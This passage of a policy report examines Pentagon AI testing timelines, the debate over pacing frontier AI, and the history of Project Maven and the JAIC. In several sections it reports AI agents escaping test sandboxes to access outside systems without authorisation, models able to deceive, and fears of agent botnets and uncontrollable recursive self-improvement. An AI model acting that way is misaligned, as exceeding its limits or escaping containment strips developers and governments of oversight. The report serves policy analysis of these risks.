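Next, analysts use the model at the pace of a real operation while testers slip errors into its output and count how many the analysts catch. This is the test that would measure automation bias. A technology founder writing in War on the Rocks compares testing both the model and the analysts to driving, where a car has to pass an inspection and the driver needs a licence.

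Testers repeat all their tests when a supplier changes its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends making this retesting routine, with shared tasks and measures that let the Pentagon compare models and track their progress.

### Whether 30 days is enough

By a statistical rule of thumb, if a model makes no errors in a series of independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without an error, and a single error would mean more trials. A computer can process 3,000 images in a day, but ten analysts who each judge 30 cases a day would need ten working days to get through that many cases.

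A month could be enough to retest an updated model on a familiar task if the images, answers and analysts are ready. A new task would probably take longer, because someone has to collect the images and verify what they show. A new engineer can also wait most of a year for a security clearance. Pentagon computing facilities take six to 18 months to accredit, and classified ones may take more than two years.

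Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has little of this ready and relies on suppliers' benchmarks. Congress authorised a testing sandbox and a joint evaluation team in the fiscal 2026 defence act, but by August 2026 the department had set up neither, although the deadlines had passed.

Hegseth's 30-day rule would be easier to defend if it covered only ordinary work and targeting required a separate test. Companies could also let the Pentagon try models before public release, which would give it more time for testing without breaking the rule.

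### If the testing never ends

Supporters of speed see such a list of tests as the start of the problem. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 under an urgent request. It flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it. Steckler wants to keep testing, but he explains that each failed programme or cost overrun encourages new Pentagon rules, and that staff learn compliance matters more than anything else. Officials who add tests rarely get blamed when troops have to wait for equipment.

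Ukraine, by contrast, has cut the time it takes to test and approve an unmanned system from one to two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. Hegseth's supporters can add that enemies may not wait for lengthy testing either. In September, experts warned that the US military must learn to counter fast, reckless AI agents that may run with less oversight (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*).

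Steckler replies that the amount of testing should depend on the system. Ukraine's method suits cheap, expendable drones that a pilot controls, but it suits a targeting model less well because a wrong strike cannot be undone and may go unnoticed. Rushing can also cause delays. THAAD, an American missile defence system, failed tests for years, and its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The Army did not field it until 2008, 16 years after the contract.

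Kane and Chaudhry would speed up a different check, the security approval for military networks, which can take 12 to 18 months. They would make provisional approval normal for models that change often and monitor those models afterwards. They would not relax the separate test of whether a model does its job. If they are right about what causes the delay, the Pentagon could save months without fielding an untested model.

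A shortage of testers also makes testing slow. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office, by about half according to Kane and Chaudhry and by nearly 74% according to Steckler. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry want Hegseth to create a separate pace-setting project for staff, computing power, data and evaluation, with two years to show results. They also say the existing projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations. The reasons aren't public, but waiving rules evidently did not guarantee that the projects would meet the deadline.

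The reply is weakest on when testing should end. Kane and Chaudhry want a comparison with human analysts but propose no threshold for passing, so a cautious official could always ask for another round of tests. Matching the analysts' accuracy would be an obvious threshold, but it may be too low, because a model that is as accurate as they are but proposes ten times as many targets will make ten times as many mistakes.

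Michael accepts some checks. He has said the military is developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He and Steckler could probably agree that a supply forecast needs less testing than a strike. They would still have to settle who sets the level of risk and whether a commander may go ahead before the test results are in.

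Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers the middle position too permissive. She argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support, because often the only difference is that decision support involves a person, who is prone to automation bias. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that large general models should meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical and defence systems.

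Supporters of testing can answer that an analyst with time and other sources can catch mistakes that an autonomous weapon would act on. Some analysts can do this in some conditions, and the trial with deliberate errors would show which analysts and which conditions. If analysts working at the pace of a real campaign let most of the errors through, Khlaaf would be right about that task.

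## The case for slowing the race and limiting military uses

Tests can show whether a model is good enough at a particular job, but not whether companies should keep building more powerful models at the present pace or whether there are jobs that armed forces should never give to a model. Some critics argue that companies are improving frontier AI faster than anyone is learning to control it, so winning the race to build it would not make a country safe. Others want governments to bar or tightly limit certain military uses, however good the models become.

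### Why winning might not make a country safe

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If models take over most of that work, they could start to improve much faster, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. To control a model, people must be able to predict what it will do, notice when it does something else and correct it. They have to learn this afresh for more capable models, and they may not learn it any faster just because the models arrive sooner. A country that wins a race to AI it cannot control is the first to endanger its own companies and networks, unlike a navy that wins a race to build submarines and gains more vessels it can command.

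In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The signatories wanted governments to be ready to slow AI progress if necessary, as Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet.

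In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September to start slowing AI development. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and AI agents had accessed outside systems without authorisation during tests. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally badly behaved group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

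Amodei also addressed how researchers could use the extra time. When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believes that another year or two of this work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is his judgment as head of a company that builds the models, and nobody can yet say how much a year of research would improve safety.

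Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

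Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the incidents that alarmed Amodei, because the agents involved were still being tested.

Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wants the United States to use some of its lead to make AI safer while staying ahead.

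### How people with security careers responded

Few people with national security careers have publicly endorsed a slowdown, and no retired American general or admiral appears to have backed Amodei's proposal by early December. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, came closest when he said proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration, but he was commenting on a book and did not call for a halt. Others have accepted much of the warning but not the proposed remedy.

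Connor Martin is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former deputy director of the Treasury committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology" during the summer's tests. He also points to Anthropic's report that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, the kind of misuse he had worried about in government.

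Martin argues that if models become more capable than the people who train them, those people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. This overstates the case, because commanders direct specialists who know much more than they do, and the specialists usually obey. It is harder to know whether a very capable model would accept correction, and its capability alone is not enough to tell. Martin explains the appeal of pacing more than he advocates it. He considers an indefinite pause impractical if someone will eventually build the technology anyway, and sees pacing as a way to add enough "drag" to get safeguards in place.

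Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also wanted governments to act. His column before the September summit, *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), urged the two leaders to put the threat of frontier AI at the top of their agenda. Someone can support such talks without wanting American companies to slow down first.

Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat about to chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, is worried about AI but has not endorsed a slowdown. In April he called the Mythos model's ability to break into secure systems a "holy heck" moment, but said nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, according to Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* (2026). By September he wanted Congress to set safety standards by the end of the year. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called talk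 of human extinction "over the top" but feared that swarms of agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that in October he and two other Democrats introduced a bill on AI risk management and security.

Republican Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, said in 2023 that a pause made no sense unless China joined it, according to Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development*. In November 2026, he and Democrat Maria Cantwell told the White House that the country's defences were not keeping pace with AI-enabled attacks. They asked for strong security standards for AI agents and faster deployment of defensive AI, as reported in *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). A slowdown could hurt defenders as well as attackers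 if the best defence against hostile AI is better AI.

Senator Mark Warner attributed that autumn's computer outages to the rush to fix weaknesses found by AI agents, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). He said organisations used to find a possible weakness once a week or once a month, while AI agents now find hundreds. If he is right, defenders already have more warnings than they can handle, and time would help them more than a better model for finding weaknesses. But the country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems, so the outages are uncertain evidence for either view.

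In August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and retired Navy captain Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration about its oversight of frontier models. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, supported both keeping America's lead and protecting the country from serious risks. Warner's office (2026) complained of "unpredictable" oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk. The administration rejects a slowdown, but according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, it had by then blocked the release of new Anthropic and OpenAI models on national security grounds and later reversed itself.

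Other security veterans put winning the race first. Republican Senator Tom Cotton, a former Army officer, said in November 2025 that winning it would be critical to national security "for decades to come", according to Sen. Chris Coons's office (2025). McDaniel Wicker, a former Air Force intelligence officer, compared the present with having the atomic bomb just after the Second World War. He told Svab (2026), in *Is America Winning The AI Race?*, that China would press its advantage if the United States fell far behind. Wicker now works for a company that sells AI analysis to the government, so he also has a commercial interest.

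### A security problem or an engineering fault?

The agents that reached outside systems in mid-2026 are the strongest recent evidence for slowing down, but people disagree about what went wrong. Amodei and Martin see a security problem because the agents exceeded the limits of their task to achieve a goal. Defence organisations already worry about trusted insiders who misuse their access. An AI agent could do similar damage much faster and without hostile intent.

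The incidents can also look like an engineering fault. Companies run risky tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from everything else. If a sandbox has a hole, engineers can close it. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI paused its testing to improve the isolation. When Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected a slowdown in September, he did not discuss the cause, but he said that any technology carries risks when an organisation integrates it, which is closer to this view. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions industry-wide negligence as a possible explanation, though he thinks the safety problem is real either way.

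The remedy depends on the explanation. If poor isolation was the whole problem, companies might be able to fix it in weeks. If the agents' behaviour was also to blame, more capable agents will look for holes that the engineers have missed. Testers could learn something by checking whether agents still try to escape a repaired sandbox. An agent that tries and fails is well contained, but nobody should assume it will stay within its limits elsewhere.

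Better isolation would help the armed forces less than it would help a company. A military agent has to use live networks to do its job, so the Pentagon cannot keep it in a sandbox after testing. Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, who serves on the Armed Services Committee, said the danger of runaway AI applies to the Pentagon as much as to anyone else. He accused the department of avoiding its responsibility to assess it, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*.

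### Which uses would stay wrong if the models worked?

Objections based on errors weaken as models improve, so critics who want a permanent ban need a reason that would hold even if the model made no mistakes. The clearest example is mass surveillance, because a model that accurately analysed every American's messages, movements and purchases would threaten privacy more than one that often got them wrong. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that such large-scale analysis conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

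The case against fully autonomous weapons is more mixed. Toh and Ayoub warn that AI reduces people to "data points on a screen" and could make soldiers less sensitive to killing. Greater accuracy would not remove that danger and might make it worse, since soldiers who trust a system have less reason to look closely at the people it selects. But whether soldiers become less sensitive is an empirical question, and those who fire missiles from a distance already see targets on screens. Critics can also argue that a person should answer for each decision to kill, which is a moral view that no test could confirm or refute.

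According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions and ended with limits only on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. To the extent that Anthropic limits weapons use because present models are unreliable, it could one day lift that limit, but better models would give it no reason to lift the limit on surveillance.

Toh and Ayoub focus more on cost, civilian harm and the influence of contractors than on permanent bans. They note that the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that combine AI with augmented reality. The partnership did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army has since moved the contract to Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times its original budget. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether rising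 spending means a tool is useful, because the military keeps its lists of AI systems secret and suppliers may withhold performance data even from the Pentagon.

They also object that technology companies help shape the rules for buying, testing and overseeing their own products. Hegseth has meanwhile sharply cut the Pentagon's work on assessing civilian harm. People with a financial interest in finding a system safe would then have more influence than those responsible for assessing the harm it could do to civilians. Toh and Ayoub call for "checks and balances", including independent oversight, so much of their report would also appeal to someone who only wants better testing.

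Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, doubt that faster targeting wins wars. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, they recall that the US Army expected sensors and electronics to transform the Vietnam War, but the Viet Cong found simple ways around them. In the 1991 Gulf War, officials and contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Congress's auditors later found that destroying each target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions.

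This history is a good reason to distrust early claims about a weapon, but a poorer guide to what the weapon will eventually do, since guided bombs later became standard equipment. Abou-Elias and Hartung are also too harsh in writing that Hegseth's strategy measures success only by the speed of adoption, because the strategy also calls for measures of mission impact. Their more lasting point is that AI may shift attention from why a force chose its targets to how quickly it hits them. Even a perfect model would not make a war succeed if its aims were unachievable. They want "firm policy guardrails" but do not name any use they would ban.

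A ban would have to specify which weapons it covered. In May, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs an Armed Services subcommittee, said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael agreed that the directive needed updating. He cited a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. People could hardly approve each shot in that time. A ban could exempt weapons that destroy only incoming missiles and still cover those that target people.

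A ban that covered only the choice of targets would not cover errors that language models could make in relaying orders. Toh and Ayoub describe an entry in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest that would use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for machines. The model would not choose the target, but it could send the swarm to the wrong place if it mistranslated the order.

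Michael mainly objects to companies writing limits into their contracts. He says a model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation" if a user broke the supplier's terms, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. Congress could meet that objection by passing the limits itself, so that commanders knew them before an operation began. Existing law may not be enough. Warner called the Pentagon's promise to follow the law "cold comfort" when its leaders had sidelined career military lawyers, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner Condemns Pentagon Pressure Campaign Targeting Anthropic*.

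### Cheating, China and commercial motives

Opponents of a slowdown say nobody could verify it. AI training is harder to spot by satellite than the construction of a missile silo, and a company could keep working on a model it had promised to delay. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies, where they could check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company trained its models as it claimed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, however, while AI companies have let evaluators in voluntarily and could presumably ask them to leave. A US law could make access mandatory at American companies, but it would not put evaluators inside Chinese ones.

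The objection about China is harder to answer. Trump puts it as "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Michael told senators in May that the United States was six to 12 months ahead. If American companies progressed half as fast while Chinese companies kept their pace, that lead would disappear in one to two years. By then the Americans would have delayed their own models by six to 12 months, which is at most the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

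This is why he combines pacing with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and with protection against model theft. Another answer comes from Michael's own testimony that Chinese companies were copying American models cheaply through "distillation", in which developers train one model on another's output. If China depends heavily on copying, slower American progress would slow China too. But nobody outside those companies knows how much they depend on it, and a slowdown would give them every reason to do more of their own research. A slowdown long enough to matter would therefore probably need China's agreement.

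Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a share offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and rules that are expensive to follow could keep smaller rivals out. Altman has said a slowdown must not feel like "regulatory capture" or collusion. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, said in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that no company would really slow down because each wanted the others to. The employees who signed in July are not fully independent either, since many probably own shares in their companies.

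But a slowdown would also cost these companies money. AI stocks fell after Amodei's essay, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share offering, as Martin notes. The companies' case for slowing down would be more convincing if they accepted limits that cost them more than they cost their rivals, and let outsiders enforce those limits. Suppliers that want the Pentagon to move faster have commercial interests too. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, blames excessive regulation for the West's loss of deterrence against China, and his company sells the Pentagon the Maven Smart System.

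## What Project Maven and the Joint AI Center achieved and where they stalled

Project Maven began in 2017 as a small effort to sort drone video, and a year later the Pentagon founded the Joint AI Center to spread AI through the whole department. Maven got a tool to users quickly, but the tool worked badly at first, so supporters of speed and supporters of testing can both cite the project as evidence.

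### A tool for drone video

In 2017, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Allen (2017), writing before he joined the JAIC, said a team working around the clock analysed only a fraction of what one drone produced. Much of the work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Jack Shanahan, then a senior defence intelligence official, said analysts stared at screens for six to 11 hours at a time (AIwire, 2017).

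Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, thought a computer could do the counting. To show this, a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This impressed Bob Work, the deputy defense secretary, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven. On 26 April 2017, Work signed a memo that set up Project Maven under the undersecretary for intelligence and made drone video its first job, Breaking Defense (2017) reported. Shanahan directed the project and Cukor led it.

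AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data and no lives at risk. Project Maven's first task, counting cars, met that description. But according to Manson in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Cukor and his backers always intended to use AI to target people and objects.

Maven began with six people, none of them an expert in AI or computer science. They recruited companies, university researchers and the analysts who would use the tool. Maven used neural networks. To train one to recognise trucks, people mark the trucks in many images, and a computer adjusts the network until its answers match the marks. People had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven by December 2017, and the team wanted a million by the end of January. The Pentagon's ordinary computers were almost useless for training, so Maven built its own clusters of graphics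 processors. Meanwhile, the team gave analysts unfinished versions of the tool and changed course when they complained.

Work's memo called for this in 90-day sprints, according to ExecutiveGov. The first algorithms were to recognise 38 classes of objects, and Cukor hoped each analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," he said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He had special authority to buy quickly, which gave the project about 36 months to find out what the government should do itself and what it should leave to industry.

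In early December, just over six months after the funding started, Maven's algorithms reached analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State. Most defence programmes take years to reach users. Allen called the success "frankly incredible", put the cost at about $70 million and said users praised the algorithms strongly.

Manson found that special operators in Somalia, where Maven sent its first algorithms, thought the software was useless and disconnected it. A Maven contractor worked with the operators until the models sometimes helped, and during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

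Manson's account probably deserves more weight, because she interviewed hundreds of people and had years of hindsight, while Allen wrote within weeks of the first deployment. Both accounts can be partly right, since an analyst often has time to check a doubtful alert but a team in the middle of a raid may not.

Cukor accepted such failures as a necessary part of progress. He pushed the armed forces to use minimally tested systems in real wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve the systems and teach troops when to trust them. Maven's growth partly supports his argument. In 2018 it reached more than 60 sites, at least eight in Afghanistan, and its algorithms also began to analyse text, photographs and security-camera footage. But many potential users were still reluctant. Years later Cukor told Manson that the technology had "dark parts" and that the country should know its flaws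 when using it.

### Google's withdrawal

Google was one of the companies building Maven's algorithms. In 2018 employees and then the public learned of its role, which raised the question of whether technology companies should write algorithms for war, according to C4ISRNET (2018). After strong protests, Google decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise less than seven years later.

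Google's withdrawal from Maven did less immediate damage than the publicity suggested. Google's algorithms kept supporting the project in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work, so the Pentagon lost the same tool twice for reasons unrelated to its performance. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place.

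Palantir joined Project Maven in 2018 and developed a platform for displaying video and detections, which became the Maven Smart System. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020, well before it was used more widely in war.

One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten civilians in a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. He wrote that they would have lived if Maven's algorithms had been running on the drone's camera feed without delay. Maven had no part in the strike, so nobody can test the claim. It also depends on an algorithm reading the scene correctly, which is hard to assume given Maven's early error rate.

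### The JAIC's mandate and money

On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor and no relation to the general, ordered the creation of the JAIC. It was to speed up the delivery of AI tools, spread their use and coordinate a department with roughly 600 AI projects, MeriTalk reported. The centre would report to the chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The services and agencies kept authority over projects worth less than $15 million a year, according to Breaking Defense (2018).

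Military Times (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted the first projects under way within 90 days and planned for the JAIC to take over Maven. The JAIC seems never to have fully done so. Jack Shanahan, by then its director, counted Maven among its early initiatives in March 2019, but Maven is not on the centre's list of six initiatives for that year. Another agency eventually absorbed many of Maven's main lines of work.

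In the summer of 2018 the JAIC had a handful of people, no money and no permanent offices, as Shanahan recalled in the JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019). The staff figures below come mainly from the JAIC's *A Timeline of Transformation*, which ends in July 2020, and the plan to double the staff comes from Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022*.

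| Year | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 30 at the end of December | None in the first months |
| 2019 | 143 at the end of December | Most of the fiscal 2019 budget arrived in March |
| 2020 | More than 200 by July | $208.8 million requested for fiscal 2020 |
| 2021 | Plan to double the staff in fiscal 2021 | Recent requests of about $200 million a year |

In August 2019 Shanahan spoke of more than 60 government employees, while the timeline records more than 90 people on board that summer. The larger figure may include contractors.

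The JAIC's budget was less secure than the $208.8 million request suggests. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows plans for only $34.1 million a year from 2021 to 2024, a drop of more than 80%. Later requests did not fall that far, but this was the plan while Shanahan was hiring in 2019. That October he called reliable funding a challenge as he tried to recruit experts, according to Rivers's *John Shanahan* (2019). In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin pledged $1.5 billion over five years, FedScoop reported, which would have raised the budget to about $300 million a year. The CDAO absorbed the JAIC in 2022, with most of those five years remaining.

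The JAIC's share of the Pentagon's AI money is hard to determine. FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center* compared the center's request with $927 million for military AI in fiscal 2020, which would make its share more than a fifth. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* counted $4 billion for AI research and development, which would make it about a twentieth. Congress had told the defense secretary to define AI by 13 August 2019, but he did not, according to *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019). Without a definition, a service that wanted to avoid the $15 million rule could presumably argue that its project was not AI.

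### What the first projects delivered

Shanahan told senators in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019) that the JAIC needed "early, demonstrable wins". He began with work where a mistake was unlikely to kill anyone.

The predictive maintenance project covered H-60 helicopters. A model looks for patterns in maintenance and sensor data that precede a fault, so mechanics can replace a part before it fails. Shanahan chose the H-60 because there was enough data to train algorithms and the JAIC could define its expected return in advance. The centre delivered an engine health model to Special Operations Command.

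For disaster response, the JAIC reused tools and lessons from Maven and produced basic working versions of software for mapping the edge of a wildfire and assessing damage. The cyber project, which aimed to detect intruders on Pentagon networks, later became part of a broader information warfare initiative that passed 19 AI models to operational users. The JAIC also gave other offices a program for classifying text. In spring 2020, it built Project Salus, a forecasting dashboard that helped the National Guard and US Northern Command respond to Covid-19.

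This is a respectable output for an office that had no money in 2018. But the timeline is the JAIC's own account, and a product listed as "delivered" may not have stayed in use. The timeline also omits how many helicopter hours were gained, fires mapped or intrusions caught. The missing H-60 figure is the most disappointing, since Shanahan had chosen that project partly because its return could be measured.

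The JAIC made less progress on combat. The only joint warfighting achievement the timeline lists from 2019 is that the JAIC "aligned lines of effort" with the department's concepts. In May 2020 the centre hired Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, as lead integrator for this work.

The JAIC also spread its money thinly. An equal split of its fiscal 2020 request among its six initiatives and its shared platform would have given each about $30 million, less than half of what Maven had spent on drone video by the end of 2017.

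### A shared platform and a change of role

The shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, was meant to bring together the data, computing power and software tools for training models, which teams would otherwise have to find on their own, as Maven had done. It would also offer tools for testing and deploying the models, so that each new team could build on earlier work.

The JAIC had run two pilot programmes on the platform by the end of 2019 and began using it for projects with the combatant commands the next spring. There was demand for it. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), reported that people across the department wanted shared libraries of algorithms, common rules for safe experimentation and a record of what had worked. But the platform had to run on the department's common cloud computing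 service, so the JAIC could not expand it faster than the department moved to the cloud.

In 2020 the JAIC announced "JAIC 2.0", a plan to put less effort into building its own products and more into helping the services build theirs. Nand Mulchandani, who became acting director when Shanahan retired that June, wanted more scale and attributed the change to lessons from "successes and setbacks" in the first initiatives. The published explanation does not identify the setbacks.

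One reason for the shift was that two hundred people could not write software for every part of so large a department, but they could provide tools and advice to thousands of developers elsewhere. In 2019, Shanahan had already planned a second kind of project, in which a service or command would run the work with the JAIC's help. But the shift was incomplete. Mulchandani still stressed joint warfighting at a press conference in July 2020, after the centre had taken on its new contractor.

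### The obstacles inside and outside the JAIC

Shanahan spoke frankly about what held the centre back, and outsiders can check much of what he said against RAND's study. Tarraf and colleagues held 59 interview sessions at the Pentagon and 43 elsewhere, mostly in industry. Shanahan's office commissioned the study, so its main recommendation, a stronger JAIC, warrants some caution. The study also criticises the JAIC itself, which had no five-year plan.

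Shanahan told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that he was in a "war for talent". In its first months, the JAIC relied mainly on officers whom the services had lent for six months at a time. They would leave soon after learning the job. Tarraf and colleagues found that the department had no clear way to develop AI specialists or track those it had. New recruits could also wait a long time for permission to see the data they needed.

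"We have to liberate data across the department," Shanahan said. Some data had not been kept, because computers had too little storage or software saved only a summary of the raw readings. Offices that had data were often reluctant to share it because they wanted to keep their influence or feared that someone else would leak it. Shared data could still be hard to interpret. Tarraf and colleagues give the example of an Army database that might record how many tanks a base has but not whether the number includes tanks that don't run.

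Shanahan put the move to a department-wide cloud first in his list of what the JAIC needed to succeed. In 2017, Allen had observed that the Pentagon had spent years and billions of dollars moving to the cloud without planning for AI training. The JAIC was supposed to provide the tools, but other offices were responsible for the networks and computers those tools would run on.

The JAIC's founding memo told the services to coordinate large AI projects with the centre, but gave it no control over the projects' funding or execution. It could not stop duplicate projects, and Tarraf and colleagues doubted that it could do much more than catalogue them. The services were already diverging, with the Army's AI strategy focused on combat and the Air Force's on data and infrastructure.

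RAND's stronger remedy was to give the JAIC legal powers over AI budgets and staff in the services. Breaking Defense (2019) pointed out that this would need a new law and would reverse Congress's recent efforts to return power to the service chiefs. Congress went part of the way in the fiscal 2021 defence act, which gave the JAIC's director limited purchasing authority and put the centre under the deputy defence secretary.

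Shanahan often spoke of the "valley of death", the gap in which promising prototypes fail to become lasting programmes. AI widens this gap because a model may need retraining every few days, or every few hours, to keep performing well. A military service that takes over a finished prototype must therefore keep paying for data, computing and engineers for as long as it uses the model. Maven had special buying authority for this, but most projects had to follow slower rules.

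Tarraf and colleagues also found that methods of testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring that it was safe and performed well, especially in systems where a failure could kill. Shanahan mentioned this problem less often. In March 2019, a senior official from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told senators that a small sticker on a stop sign could make a highly trained vision system classify it as a speed limit sign (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives within the Department of Defense*, 2021). Waiving a rule would not have produced a reliable test, because testing was a technical problem as well as a bureaucratic one.

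Deasy, the chief information officer, called the RAND report "thorough and thoughtful" and promised to use it, according to MeriTalk. But RAND's interviews ended in August 2019, so the report cannot show how well the JAIC worked after the reforms.

### Did the ethical principles slow anything?

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, after the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel, proposed a set. "Responsible" means people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the system. "Equitable" means the department tries to reduce unintended bias. "Traceable" means the department's staff understand how a system was built and can audit it. A "reliable" system has defined uses and has passed tests for them. A "governable" system lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch it off.

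There is no public record of a project that the principles delayed or stopped. The shortages of people, data, money and authority all predated the principles, which took effect in February 2020, and the JAIC hired its contractor for combat AI only three months later. But an official who dropped a proposal because of the principles would have had little reason to announce it.

The JAIC deliberately postponed riskier uses. In 2019 Shanahan said the department was learning from maintenance, disaster relief and surveillance before it applied AI to combat. This policy came before the principles. Tarraf and colleagues recommended much the same order on technical grounds. They expected office AI to be ready for wide use first and most combat AI last, because the algorithms were fragile and companies had designed them for commercial customers.

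The principles may have had little effect in either direction. Some officials later told Congress's auditors that their projects' requirements did not match them.

### What each side can claim

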